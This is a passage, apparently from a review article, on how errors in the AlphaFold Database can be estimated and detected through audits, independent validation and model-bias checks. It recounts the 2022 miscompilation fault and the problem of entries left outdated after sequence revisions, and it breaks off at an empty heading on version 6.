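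Han and colleagues took their candidate pairs from STRING, a database of protein associations, and kept only those with some evidence of physical contact. This raises the base rate above that of random pairs, but by an unknown amount, because they set no minimum for the strength of the evidence. Pairs with stronger evidence in STRING passed the filters more often, which is a good sign for the filters, since AlphaFold's scores do not use STRING.

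Han, Narain and colleagues, in *Systematic exploration of predicted quaternary structures within pandemic-relevant viral proteomes*, report 5,279 high-confidence viral heterodimers that users can now browse in the AFDB. Cutoffs need retesting for each new kind of complex and each program. Dunbrack (2026), in *Rēs ipSAE adhūc loquuntur*, extended ipSAE to proteins bound to small molecules and used a cutoff of 0.5 for AlphaFold 3 but 0.8 for Boltz-2.

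### Auditing a random sample

The most direct way to estimate an error rate is to draw entries at random and check each one carefully. Random selection gives every entry the same chance of being checked, even those for proteins that nobody has studied.

Suppose a share p of all entries is wrong. The chance that one random entry is correct is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them are all correct is (1 − p)^n. The chance of meeting at least one fault is therefore:

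P(at least one fault) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Entries checked | If 4% are wrong | If 0.1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 87% | 5% |
| 100 | 98% | 10% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 63% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% |

An auditor has to check 74 entries for a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects 4% of the database, but 2,995 for one that affects 0.1%. In a database of 241 million structures, the rarer fault would still affect 241,000.

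The same formula applies when an audit finds no errors. If an auditor checks n entries and all are correct, the error rate of the whole database could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence). For 300 entries, that is about 1%, or 2.4 million structures in the AFDB.

These figures assume that the auditor recognises every fault, which is optimistic for silent errors. If the check catches only half of them, p in the formula becomes p/2, and the sample needed to detect a fault affecting 4% of entries rises from 74 to 149. Looking at the structure and its scores would catch almost no silent errors. A useful audit needs evidence from outside the database, such as new experiments, and their cost limits the sample size.

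Random sampling also works poorly for rare classes of protein. Suppose a class makes up 0.1% of a database and half of its entries are wrong. An audit of 1,000 random entries will include one member of the class on average, with a 37% chance of including none. The class adds only 0.05 percentage points to the total error rate, so the overall estimate can be accurate yet give no information about the errors in this class, which matter to biologists who study those proteins.

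The usual solution is stratified sampling. The auditor divides the database into groups, or strata, draws a separate random sample from each, and combines the results according to the size of each group:

overall error rate = Σ (share of group h in the database) × (error rate found in group h)

Checking 50 entries from the rare class would put its error rate at about 50%, give or take 14 percentage points. Without the weights, an audit that deliberately included many suspicious proteins would overstate the error rate of the whole database.

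Confidence label and type of organism are obvious ways to group the complexes, because the pass rate varies so much between organisms. Narrowe and Elofsson's results suggest another group, proteins whose relatives form complexes with themselves. Leucine zippers, in which two helices wrap around each other, also deserve their own group. *Assessing the validity of leucine zipper constructs predicted by AlphaFold* used laboratory data on 1,928 possible pairs, of which only 286 were likely to bind, and found that AlphaFold had a high false-positive rate.

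Another way is to group entries by structural similarity. When Han and colleagues clustered the complexes that passed their filters, the largest 1% of the clusters with more than one member held about 25% of the entries. A random sample of 100 would include about 25 from these clusters. If members of a cluster share their errors, checking those 25 provides less information than checking 25 unrelated entries. Small clusters were also more likely to have no similar complex in the PDB, so sampling in proportion to cluster size checks the fewest entries where outside evidence is scarcest.

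### Combining a few measurements with many predictions

Researchers often want an average that errors in the database might distort, such as the share of proteins that form homodimers, and do not need to know which entries are wrong. Estimating it from AlphaFold's predictions alone uses a huge sample but includes AlphaFold's bias, which laboratory results avoid at the expense of a small sample. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to combine both kinds of data.

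The method needs predictions for a large number N of proteins, and both a prediction and a trusted measurement for a smaller number n. Write f for the prediction and Y for the truth, each equal to 1 if the protein forms a homodimer and 0 if it does not. The researcher averages the predictions over the large set, then subtracts the average error found in the small set:

corrected mean = (mean of f over N proteins) − (mean of f − Y over n proteins)

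If both sets are random samples from the same population, the first term is on average E(f), the population mean of the predictions, and the second is on average E(f) − E(Y). Subtracting the second from the first cancels the bias and leaves E(Y), the true mean, however bad the predictions are.

Bad predictions still cost precision. The two terms come from separate proteins, so their variances add:

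variance = σ²(f) / N + σ²(f − Y) / n

Here σ²(f) is the variance of the predictions, and σ²(f − Y) is the variance of their errors. Because N is very large, the first term is close to zero. Measurements alone would give a variance of σ²(Y) / n, so the method helps when the errors vary less than the true values do.

As a made-up example, suppose AlphaFold predicts that 31% of a million proteins form homodimers. A laboratory tests 400 proteins drawn at random from the same population:

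| | Real homodimer | Not a homodimer |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted homodimer | 92 | 28 |
| Predicted not | 8 | 272 |

AlphaFold predicted 120 homodimers in this sample, but there were only 100. The average error is 20/400, or 5 percentage points, so the corrected mean is 31% − 5% = 26%. The variance of the errors is 36/400 − 0.05² = 0.0875, and the variance of the truth is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. This gives three possible answers, each with a 95% confidence interval:

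| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Predictions alone | 31% ± 0.1 |
| Measurements alone | 25% ± 4.2 |
| Corrected mean | 26% ± 2.9 |

The predictions alone give the narrowest interval, but it is centered on the wrong value because it reflects only sample size and not AlphaFold's bias. The laboratory would have to test about 860 proteins instead of 400 to match the corrected mean's precision with measurements alone.

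Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the method on AlphaFold predictions. Cells often attach small chemical groups to proteins after making them, and biologists wanted to know whether these modifications occur more often in disordered regions. An earlier study had used AlphaFold structures to decide which residues were disordered. Angelopoulos and colleagues took 10,803 residues from this study for which they had trusted labels, and repeatedly treated only a random subset as labeled. They estimated the odds ratio, which compares the odds of disorder for modified and unmodified residues and equals 1 if there is no association.

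Treating the predictions as truth significantly overestimated the association and gave an interval that was far too narrow. The corrected method needed 316 labels to show that the odds ratio was above 1, while using labels alone required 799. The reduction was smaller in some other fields, such as gene expression, where one question needed 764 labels instead of 900.

The simple version of the method can do worse than measurements alone if the predictions are poor. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a later version that multiplies each prediction by a weight λ. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and with a good choice of λ its variance is no higher than that of measurements alone. In the homodimer example, the best λ is about 0.74, which narrows the interval from ±2.9 to ±2.7. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with software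 for planning such studies.

*General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (Bashari, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that runs a statistical method on the real data alone and on the real and AI-generated data together. It then combines the results so that the error rate stays below a limit the user has chosen, however poor the generated data are. In one test, the procedure was used to choose which residues of an AlphaFold structure to accept while keeping the average share with large errors below the limit. For one protein, the method accepted no residues when it used real data alone with a limit of 5%. The combined procedure, with an upper limit of 10%, accepted about 14% of them.

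None of these methods greatly reduces the number of measurements needed to count silent errors, because they save measurements only to the extent that something already in the database predicts the quantity of interest. If Y records whether an entry is wrong, the natural choice for f is a warning based on the confidence score. Silent errors carry no such warning, so f does little to predict them, the best λ is close to zero, and the researcher needs about as many measurements as in an ordinary audit.

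### When the trusted sample is not representative

The correction works only if the average error in the trusted sample matches the average error in the whole database. Angelopoulos and colleagues ensured this in their experiments by drawing the trusted labels at random from the full set. Most trusted data on protein structures come from the PDB, and proteins enter the PDB because someone found them interesting and managed to determine their structure. Researchers determined many of these structures by growing crystals, which is difficult for proteins with long disordered regions.

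Suppose the 400 proteins in the example all came from the 40% of proteins that crystallise readily. AlphaFold overestimates the share of homodimers by 5 points for these proteins, but by 15 points for the other 60%. Its average error over all proteins is then 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 15 = 11 points, so the true share of homodimers is 31% − 11% = 20%. The method still subtracts 5 points and gives 26% ± 2.9, which excludes the true share. Testing 4,000 crystallisable proteins would make the result more misleading, because the interval would shrink to ±0.9 around the same wrong value.

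AlphaFold predicted homodimers for 30% of the trusted sample and 31% of the whole set, so comparing the predictions would do little to reveal that the two have different error rates. Detecting that difference requires measuring proteins that do not crystallise.

Statisticians can correct for some kinds of unrepresentative sample, and Angelopoulos and colleagues include methods for certain cases. One common approach gives more weight to the kinds of protein that are underrepresented in the sample. If large proteins are half as likely as small ones to have a known structure, each large protein in the sample can count twice. But this requires knowing what affects a protein's chance of inclusion, and every kind of protein must have some chance. Proteins that never crystallise are missing from a crystallographic sample, so weighting cannot correct for their absence. Cryo-EM, NMR and chemical cross-linking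 can provide structural data on some of these proteins, though often in less detail.

The method also assumes that the predictions are independent of the trusted measurements. AlphaFold learned from the PDB, so its errors on older PDB entries are probably smaller than its errors on unfamiliar proteins. A correction based on those entries would then be too small. Using only structures released after the training cutoff reduces this problem but leaves far fewer proteins, and some of them will still closely resemble proteins in the training data.

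## Why checks must be independent of what they check

Trusted structures can reveal AlphaFold's errors only if they do not contain the same errors. AlphaFold was trained on the PDB, and experimenters now use it to work out structures that they deposit there. Structural biologists faced a simpler form of this problem when they began to test their own models. They settled on the rule that they should not validate a model using a property that software optimised while building it (Sánchez Rodríguez, Simpkin and colleagues, 2024, *Using deep-learning predictions reveals a large number of register errors in PDB*).

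Because many crystals yield fewer measurements than the atomic model has adjustable values, refinement programs hold the bonds near their ideal lengths. The finished model then has good bond lengths whether or not the chain follows the right path, so checking those lengths doesn't show whether the path is right. The same reasoning applies to AI systems, and the review *AI-Driven De Novo Binder Design* advises protein designers to judge their models by measures independent of the training objective.

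### Free R and the geometry tests

The formula for the R factor is:

R = Σ | |F_obs| − |F_calc| | / Σ |F_obs|

|F_obs| is the measured strength of a scattered wave, and |F_calc| is the strength calculated from the model. Refinement software works to reduce this misfit, and giving it more coordinates to adjust will nearly always lower R, even if the extra detail only fits noise. Free R uses the same formula on a share of the measurements, usually 5% to 10%, that the crystallographer sets aside at the start. A real improvement to the model should lower both figures, while fitting noise lowers only R.

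Free R is a good test only if the reserved measurements don't influence the fitting. In the MsbA structures, the reserved measurements were closely related to ones the software used. Repeated selection also weakens the test, because a crystallographer who builds 200 versions of a model and keeps the one with the lowest free R has begun to optimise for free R.

Free R is also a single number for the whole structure, so it barely changes if ten residues out of 1,000 are wrong. Gao, Thorn and Thorn (2023), in *Errors in structural biology are not the exception*, warn that a good free R does not guarantee an error-free model.

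Geometry tests can locate faults in particular residues. The Ramachandran plot shows two angles, φ and ψ, that describe how the backbone twists on either side of each residue's Cα atom. Most combinations would make atoms collide, so real residues cluster in a few regions of the plot. *A New Generation of Crystallographic Validation Tools for the Protein Data Bank* (Read, Adams et al., 2011) mapped these regions using 582,000 residues from structures with a resolution better than 2 Å. More than half of the plot was empty, and only one residue in 2,000 lay outside the outer boundary. Another test, the clash score, is the number of seriously overlapping atom pairs per thousand atoms.

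In 2011, refinement programs rarely controlled the backbone angles, and Read and colleagues considered the share of Ramachandran outliers an excellent measure of accuracy. Crystallographers then began to use restraints that push residues towards the permitted regions of the Ramachandran plot. These restraints make models built from blurred maps look more plausible, but they also make the outlier share a less reliable measure of accuracy, because the software can move a misbuilt residue that would once have been an outlier into a permitted region that is still the wrong one. Some models now have no outliers, yet their residues are spread across the plot in a pattern that no real protein would show.

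Researchers have since developed new measures of backbone quality, such as CaBLAM, which refinement programs do not optimise. These measures could stop being independent checks in the same way if programs begin to optimise them.

### How validation became routine

Validation became a major concern after serious errors emerged in some published structures. The first widely used checking programs appeared in the early 1990s, when the PDB held only about 1,000 structures. In April 2008, a task force on crystal structures met at Hinxton in England to update the validation criteria. The wwPDB had recently begun requiring researchers to deposit the measurements behind crystal and NMR structures. Outsiders had lacked those measurements for most of Chang's transporter structures.

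The task force recommended ranking every structure against the whole archive and against structures of similar resolution, so that non-specialists could interpret the scores. It also proposed a summary report that journals could give to referees. Read and colleagues wrote that the recommended tests would have flagged all the notorious wrong structures they discussed.

The PDB now publishes a validation report for each entry and keeps revising the tests. In September 2025, wwPDB (2025) announced a new percentile for the Q-score, which measures how well a model agrees with its cryo-EM map. wwPDB's *Updated Validation Reports for Released PDB and EMDB Entries* (2026) describes a recalculation of all the reports. The recalculation included a better test of ligands because an outside company, Global Phasing, had noticed that the existing software was retrieving too little comparison data.

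Errors remain common despite these reports. During the COVID-19 pandemic, laboratories released more than 2,000 structures of coronavirus proteins. A group of specialists, the Coronavirus Structural Task Force, examined them with software and, in selected cases, by hand. They first blamed the errors on haste. But the crystal structures fitted their data about as well as other structures in the PDB, so the rest of the archive probably has similar problems. Many of the errors were systematic, because they came from a step in the procedure that other laboratories also used.

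An error in published structures of the coronavirus polymerase, the enzyme that copies the virus's genes, shows how agreement between structures can mislead. In the first structure of the enzyme, from the 2003 SARS virus, nine residues at one end of a chain were in the wrong positions along the backbone. The loop before them was missing from the map, which was also too blurred for their side chains to be identified. At least 12 later structures used this model as a template, directly or indirectly. They agreed with one another but repeated the mistake, even when their own maps were sharp enough to reveal it. After the task force published the case, most of the entries were corrected.

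### AlphaFold as a check on experimental structures

The polymerase mistake is a register error, in which the backbone follows roughly the right path but each residue is assigned the identity of one a few places along the chain. Such errors are hard to find because the backbone geometry can look normal. Large side chains serve as landmarks in a sharp map, but at 3 to 5 Å resolution they may be too blurred to recognise.

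Sánchez Rodríguez and colleagues looked for register errors by comparing deposited structures with AlphaFold 2's predictions of which residues touch. Their program, conkit-validate, works as follows:

1. For each pair of residues, AlphaFold 2 gives the probability of every possible range of distances. The program adds up the probabilities for distances of up to 8 Å and keeps the most likely contacts, one for every two residues in the chain.
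2. It lists the contacts in the deposited structure.
3. It slides one set of contacts along the other, allowing gaps, until as many as possible coincide.
4. If the best match requires renumbering at least five consecutive residues, it reports a possible register error and suggests the new numbering as a correction.

Suppose AlphaFold predicts contacts between residues 40 and 75 and between residues 42 and 73, but the deposited structure has contacts between 41 and 75 and between 43 and 73. Moving one strand by one residue makes both contacts match.

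The method does not use the density map, so a blurred map does not weaken it. It is less independent of the PDB, because AlphaFold 2 was trained on many of the structures it was used to check. However, AlphaFold 2's predictions also draw on evidence of which residues evolved together, and this evidence should fit only the correct register.

A mismatch can have other causes, so the team discarded a possible error in any of three cases:

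- The region had fewer than two predicted contacts per residue.
- AlphaFold's mean pLDDT there was below 65.
- The predicted and deposited shapes differed greatly, which suggested a poor prediction or another conformation of the protein.

The program found 12,674 possible register errors in 2,954 of 16,662 structures (17%) with resolutions of 3 to 5 Å. Many were repeats, because a structure can contain several copies of a chain and the PDB can hold several structures of the same protein. Without the repeats, there were 4,606. Two-thirds shifted the chain by a single residue, and the possible errors together affected only 2.3% of all residues. About 10% of structures at 3.0 Å contained a possible error, compared with about 20% of those between 3.7 and 5.0 Å.

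To check these results, the team looked for crystal structures of the same proteins at 2.5 Å or better, where the register should be much clearer. They found matches for 403 of the 4,606 errors. For 350 of these (87%), the program detected no error in the sharper structure, so that structure supported AlphaFold's register. This is good evidence that those errors were real, even if AlphaFold had seen the sharper structure in training. But AlphaFold may be right less often for proteins with no such structure, because it could not have learned the right answer from one.

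The team also applied the suggested corrections and compared the results with the original maps. The local fit improved in about 80% of cases, for both crystal and cryo-EM structures. That figure only approximates the share of alarms that were right, since a true correction might not improve the fit to a very poor map, and a false one might improve it slightly because the replacement fragment had better geometry.

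Other tests missed most of these errors. Regions with a possible register error had only slightly more geometry faults than random regions of the same structures. Another program, checkMySequence, compares the side chains with the map and needs at least ten affected residues to detect an error. It could have found 1,556 of the 4,606 errors but reported only 90, probably because many of the maps were too blurred. It also reported errors that conkit-validate had not. In 70% of those structures, conkit-validate had detected the same error, but its filters had discarded it. The filters therefore remove some real errors as well as false alarms.

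An alarm shows only that AlphaFold and the deposited structure disagree. Either may be wrong, or both may be right:

- **The deposited structure was probably wrong.** In a bacterial flavoprotein, even a 1.6 Å structure disagreed with AlphaFold. The same laboratory later deposited structures with AlphaFold's register.
- **AlphaFold was probably wrong.** For a tick protein that prevents blood clotting, two crystal structures and two NMR structures all disagreed with the prediction.
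- **Both were right.** Two very sharp crystal structures of the bacterial protein FimH have different registers in one strand, apparently because neighbouring molecules press on it differently.

The program raised a clear false alarm on calcineurin, a human protein that can switch between two folds. Its crystal structure contains both folds, one in each of two chains, and the density map supports the less common one. The program treated the less common fold as an error and changed it to resemble the other, which made the fit worse.

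### What can check a prediction

With geometry tests of little use and no density map for most AFDB entries, checking a prediction requires evidence from elsewhere.

New experimental structures are the most direct test of AlphaFold's predictions, provided that AlphaFold had no access to them. *Biomolecular Interaction Prediction in the Pre‐ and Post‐AlphaFold Era*, an evaluation of predicted complexes, tested AlphaFold only on structures released after its training data ended. The evaluation also blocked templates released after the start of the month in which each structure appeared, because AlphaFold could otherwise have copied the answer from the PDB while making the prediction.

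New experimental structures reveal substantial errors in predictions, even for single chains. *Flexible fitting of AlphaFold2-predicted models to cryo-EM density maps using elastic network* (Alshammari, He and Wriggers, 2024) compared 137 predicted chains with cryo-EM structures and found that 18 had a TM-score below 0.80. Bending four of the worst models to fit the maps improved them but did not fully correct them. The score for one respiratory protein rose from 0.52 to only 0.69.

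CASP, the contest that AlphaFold 2 won in 2020, collects predictions before the answers are public. CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques for Protein* (2026) describes the procedure. Experimenters tell the organisers about structures they expect to finish soon, and the organisers publish only the sequences. After the deadline, independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental structures. Assessors may not compete in the part of the contest they judge. More than 100 groups submitted over 120,000 models to CASP16 in 2024, and the results suggested that progress had plateaued after the large gains of 2020 and 2022.

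CASP17, held in 2026, focused on problems that AI still handles badly, such as antibodies bound to their targets, drug-like ligands, RNA and proteins with several shapes. A team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took first place in several categories at the conference in Rome, as 毛 and 杨 (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* for Xinhua. Their system runs several prediction programs on the same protein and selects the best candidate.

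CASP is a fair way to compare methods, but it cannot be used to estimate the AFDB's error rate because its first sixteen rounds used only 1,300 targets in total and the organisers choose hard ones. In their call for targets, the organisers advise experimenters that a protein is probably unsuitable if AlphaFold 3 can produce a high-quality model of it. This advice could exclude silent errors if experimenters judge quality by AlphaFold's confidence score instead of by their own data.

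The contest also depends on modest public funding. *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), lists a grant of $638,990 for 2023 to a project that ended in May 2025. CASP17 still went ahead, and its website continues to name an NIH institute as its sponsor.

The CAMEO project runs a similar test every week. The PDB publishes the sequences of forthcoming entries a few days before their structures, and CAMEO sends some of these sequences to automatic prediction servers before the structures are released. Its targets are more like ordinary PDB entries than CASP's are, but they still include only proteins whose structures someone has managed to determine.

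NMR and chemical cross-linking can test predictions without a crystal. AlphaFold did well on both in the large comparisons mentioned earlier. *NMR Spectroscopy for the Validation of AlphaFold2 Structures* points out that NMR is done on proteins in solution, which avoids distortions from crystal packing. Both kinds of measurement are independent of AlphaFold, but they are useful as checks only if a wrong structure would give a different result.

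Checks missed an error in a predicted complex of two human proteins, MAGEA4 and RAD18. AlphaFold 2 had placed a helix from RAD18 against MAGEA4, and both NMR measurements and mutations seemed to support the model. *Crystal structure of MAGEA4 MHD-RAD18 R6BD reveals a flipped binding mode compared* later showed that the helix binds the other way round and that the predicted pairs of touching residues were completely wrong. The helix covers much the same patch of MAGEA4 in either direction, so experiments that identified the patch could not reveal the mistake.

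Running a second structure predictor is much cheaper than doing an experiment. If the two predictions differ, at least one is probably wrong, or the protein has more than one shape. Agreement is harder to interpret because nearly all structure predictors were trained on the PDB.

Suppose two programs are each wrong for 10% of a certain kind of protein. If their errors are independent, both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time. Even if they always make the same mistake when both are wrong, only 1.2% of the predictions they agree on are wrong (1/82). But if half of each program's errors come from a shared cause, such as a gap in the PDB, the figure rises to about 6%. If all their errors are shared, it is 10%, the same as for one program alone.

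ESMFold does not use an alignment, so it may avoid mistakes that a misleading alignment causes in AlphaFold. The two could still share errors that come from the PDB. AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 have more in common, and if the fold they both predict for BCCIPα is wrong, it would be an example of a shared error.

General-purpose AI agents may not be much more independent. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) found that coding agents predicted structures reasonably well when they could search sequence and structure databases, but much less accurately when they couldn't. The agents were barely better than chance at choosing between their own attempts. *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* (Ouyang) argues that such models recall known structures instead of working them out. If so, an agent that agrees with AlphaFold may be reproducing the same PDB entry.

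### When AlphaFold helps to solve the structures that test it

Experimenters often use AlphaFold's predictions to interpret their data. Kovalevskiy and colleagues counted about 850 PDB entries up to January 2023 that were linked to papers using AlphaFold. If some of AlphaFold's mistakes remain in the deposited structures, later tests against those structures will overstate its accuracy. For example, if AlphaFold misplaces 10% of residues and experimenters leave a quarter of them uncorrected, a comparison with the deposited structures will show an error rate of only 7.5%.

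In crystallography, this can happen because the prediction supplies the missing phases. The electron density at a point r is:

ρ(r) = (1/V) Σ |F(h)| cos[2π h·r − φ(h)]

Each spot in a crystal's diffraction pattern corresponds to a wave, and the strengths and phases of these waves are used to calculate a map of the crystal's electron density. Because the first phases come from the predicted structure, the initial map tends to resemble that structure even where the prediction is wrong, an effect called model bias.

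*Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction* (Terwilliger, Afonine and colleagues, 2023) describes the automatic procedure that solved most of the 215 test structures. After each round of rebuilding, the procedure gave the new model back to AlphaFold as a template for a better prediction. The experimental measurements limit how far this feedback can go.

The successful structures had a median free R of 30%. Most of the 28 failures had a free R above 50%, or a very poor score for how well the search model could be placed in the crystal, or both. These measures therefore usually reveal a badly wrong prediction. Smaller mistakes can remain even in successful structures, and in a few of them the domains were right but the connections between them were wrong.

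Crystallographers can also reduce model bias by removing part of the model before calculating the map. If density for the missing part still appears, it must come mainly from the measurements. *Structural insights into a citrate transporter that mediates aluminum tolerance in barley* trimmed the side chains of an AlphaFold model before using it for molecular replacement. The final backbone differed from the prediction by about 0.8 Å, mostly in regions with lower pLDDT. The paper concluded that the bias was negligible because the final structure had better overall statistics than the starting model. Better overall statistics support the structure as a whole, but they cannot rule out bias in a few residues.

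Good data do not help if nobody compares the model with them. Dauter and colleagues examined a structure of the enzyme proteinase K at 1.0 Å, a resolution at which individual atoms are clearly visible. More than 20 side chains lay outside the electron density. The model came from an older 2.4 Å structure, and the laboratory had apparently refined it automatically without inspecting the density map. The same kind of error appeared in all 20 structures in the series. Automatic re-refinement fixed only some of the side chains, because software that makes small adjustments cannot always move one that starts too far from its true position. An error in an AlphaFold search model could persist in the same way.

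In cryo-EM, software can calculate the map without an atomic model, so a prediction doesn't normally alter the map, but it can influence how people interpret the map. At 3 Å, a map can reveal many of the errors in a wrong model, but the maps of the nuclear pore complex are far too coarse for that. Comparing AlphaFold's models with a structure built from such a coarse map tests where they fit in the complex but provides little evidence about their side chains.

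NMR structures can be affected too. Many NMR signals show that two hydrogen atoms are close together without making clear which two. *Protocol for deriving distance restraints from AlphaFold for use in solution NMR* uses distances from confident predictions to help identify the pair, and assigns 76% of its signals this way. The resulting structure therefore depends partly on AlphaFold, even though the signals were measured without it.

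Using AlphaFold to correct old PDB entries has a similar drawback. *AI-Predicted Model-Guided Rebuilding of the Experimental Structure of Mouse δ-Aminolevulinic Acid Dehydratase* describes one such correction. These corrections can make the archive more accurate, but a corrected structure is no longer a fully independent test of the prediction that guided it.

The same problem threatens conkit-validate. The structures that Sánchez Rodríguez and colleagues examined were deposited by April 2022, and most were built before AlphaFold 2 was available. A structure built from an AlphaFold model will usually have AlphaFold's register, so the program will find no discrepancy even when that register is wrong. Its contact test could then lose its value, much as the Ramachandran plot did.

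No one knows how much AlphaFold has biased recent PDB entries as a whole. One way to find out would be to compare its apparent accuracy on structures solved with and without its help, matched for resolution and difficulty. The 215 test structures are useful for this because their depositors obtained the phases by experiment. But AlphaFold has made such experiments unnecessary for most new crystal structures, so future tests will have fewer independently phased structures to use. When a prediction helped solve a structure, comparing the prediction with the experimental measurements is a fairer test than comparing it with the finished model.

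## How faults in the AlphaFold Database were noticed and corrected

A user discovered the largest known fault in the AFDB without any new experiment, by noticing that entries that should have been alike were different. Correcting such a fault takes five steps. Someone has to detect it and diagnose its cause, the database's managers have to repair the entries and notify users, and users have to replace the copies they already have. There is good evidence on how the AFDB repaired entries and notified users, less on how faults were detected and diagnosed, and almost none on whether users replaced their copies.

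### The miscompilation of 2022

On 28 July 2022 the AlphaFold Database grew to 214 million structures, of which about 4%, or roughly 8.6 million, were inaccurate. On 4 October, Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI told users that the cause was a temporary miscompilation. In a miscompilation, the compiler makes an error when translating a program into processor instructions, so the processor calculates something other than what the programmers wrote. Reading AlphaFold's public source code would not have revealed the fault, because the code was correct. The earlier releases, which covered much-studied organisms and Swiss-Prot, were not affected.

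Igor Tolstoy of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI) is the first person known to have noticed the problem. He saw that some proteins with highly similar sequences had very different pLDDT scores, and Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI credit him with alerting them. They did not say when he reported it or how they traced the cause, so the 68 days between the release and the notice cover both detection and diagnosis.

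Tolstoy's comparison worked because AlphaFold 2 should give two nearly identical sequences almost the same structure and scores. The fault affected only some of the calculations, so it could corrupt the prediction for one protein but not for a nearly identical one. Neither entry would look impossible alone, but the difference between them would not make sense.

A simple model shows how much evidence of this kind the release probably contained. Suppose the fault hit each entry independently with probability q. The chance that a group of k near-identical proteins includes both faulty and sound entries is:

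P(mixed group) = 1 − q^k − (1 − q)^k

With q at 4%, the chance that a group is mixed is about 8% for a pair, 34% for a group of ten and 87% for a group of 50. The real faults may have been more clustered than this calculation assumes, which would have left fewer mixed groups. But a database of 214 million proteins has so many groups of close relatives that even if only a small percentage were mixed, an attentive user would have plenty to find.

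Comparing a protein with its close relatives cannot detect a fault that affects them all in the same way. If the compiler had garbled every calculation in the July release, near-identical proteins would still have agreed, and only a comparison with an older release could have exposed the problem. AlphaFold's own systematic errors also tend to go undetected, since close relatives usually share them. Proteins without close relatives cannot be checked this way. Comparing only the scores, as Tolstoy seems to have done, will also miss a fault that changes the structure but leaves pLDDT high.

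Predicting each structure more than once would have been another safeguard, but most entries in the July release came from a single run. Varadi and colleagues explain that for Swiss-Prot and the much-studied organisms, the AFDB shows the most confident of five predictions, each from a different version of the network. If one of the five had gone wrong in this way, its low confidence score would have kept it out of the database.

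### Why low confidence limited the harm but hid the cause

The faulty structures had low pLDDT scores, so the errors were not silent. A chemist looking for a binding pocket would have seen the low scores and probably looked elsewhere. For this reason, Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI hoped that the bug had not significantly affected anyone's work.

But correct predictions for disordered, floppy proteins also get low scores, so anyone who opened a faulty entry could have mistaken it for one of these. Even a random audit of 100 entries might have missed the problem for this reason, although it would almost certainly have included a faulty entry.

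The users most at risk were those who treat low confidence scores as data. If 20% of proteins are truly disordered and the fault makes 4% of all entries look disordered, someone surveying the database will count about 23% as disordered. Someone searching for all proteins of a certain shape might discard low-confidence models at the start. They would then miss a well-folded protein with a faulty entry, and would never see the warning on that entry.

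### How the managers repaired the entries

The notice of 4 October came with a public list of every affected entry. *Updated AlphaFold structure predictions available for the subset affected* (Velankar and Green, 2022) announced the corrected files on 1 November, 96 days after the faulty release. The new files were numbered version 4, and the old ones remained available as version 3.

The list and the old files matter as much as the new structures. A researcher who had already published an analysis could check the list for its proteins, then compare the old and new structures to see whether the difference affected the result. The list also made it faster to repair a private copy. Varadi and colleagues give the full database's size as about 23 TiB, which takes roughly two and a half days to download over a fast connection. If the affected files were of average size, replacing only those would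 have required downloading less than 1 TiB.

In version 4, the managers also deleted about 1,000 entries whose structures had Cα atoms more than 10 Å apart, according to *Update to AlphaFold database version 4* (Goddard, 2022). These atoms were presumably in neighbouring residues, where the normal distance is about 3.8 Å. It is unclear whether the miscompilation caused these breaks too. Unlike the low scores, the breaks could only be errors, and a program could have found them in the July release by measuring one distance per residue.

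### Entries that went out of date

Unlike the miscompiled entries, which were wrong from the start, some entries became wrong later because UniProt revised its sequences while the AFDB's models stayed the same. Tsitsa and colleagues compared the AFDB's 20,504 full-length human entries, built on sequences from April 2021, with the UniProt release of June 2025. They found 631 conflicts, or 3.1%. UniProt had withdrawn 116 of these proteins as redundant and changed the length of 295. The rest had the same length but different amino acids. UniProt links 136 of the 631 proteins to diseases.

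The rate of conflicts was 2.5% in mice, 0.3% in fruit flies and 0.08% in yeast. Tsitsa and colleagues suggest that human and mouse sequences change more because more people study them. If so, the most used entries also go out of date the fastest. Zebrafish had a rate of 47%, but nearly all of its conflicts were entries that UniProt had removed in a clean-up, and only ten of the remaining sequences differed.

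One of the human cases is ZNT2, a zinc transporter linked to zinc deficiency in newborns. UniProt's current sequence has about 50 more residues than the old one, inserted around position 100. When Tsitsa and colleagues ran AlphaFold 2 on the new sequence, the parts that cross the membrane and bind zinc ended up in different places. They also reran the old sequence and got nearly the same model as the AFDB's, so the difference came from the sequence rather than variation between runs.

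AlphaFold's confidence scores do not show whether a model's sequence is out of date. pLDDT rates the model of the sequence that AlphaFold received, so a good model of an obsolete sequence keeps its high score. Comparing the sequence with UniProt's would reveal the mismatch, but common software does not make this comparison, so users have to think of it themselves. *3DSeqCheck* (Conev, Islam and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of PRAMEF26, a protein from a family that several cancers produce. UniProt now lists 478 residues, while an older model, still in use in another database, has 382 and lacks the first 96, so every residue number in it is off by 96. A biologist studying a mutation of the leucine at position 107 would find a methionine there, because the leucine is at position 11 in the model. Programs such as PyMOL will highlight residue 107 without a warning. The paper's tool aligns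 the two sequences, marks the differences and supplies a renumbered file.

Detection is easy to automate because it only requires comparing sequences. St. Jude Children's Research Hospital in Memphis built AlphaSync, a database that checks each UniProt release for new or altered sequences and runs AlphaFold 2 on them. The first check found a backlog of 60,000 outdated structures, according to St. Jude's *AlphaSync database keeps protein structure prediction resource up to date* (2025). Two later updates were much smaller. The update log on St. Jude's *AlphaSync* records 1,370 new and updated structures for the October 2025 UniProt release and 286 for the next release.

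AlphaSync matches structures to proteins by their sequences instead of their UniProt identifiers, which is safer because a protein's sequence can change while its identifier stays the same. The log also records that in March 2025 the team corrected AlphaSync's own provenance data in a few hundred files. These files listed the default settings, although the alignments had needed older versions of some software or data. The structures were fine, but anyone trying to reproduce them from the listed settings could have got different results.

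### What version 6 changed

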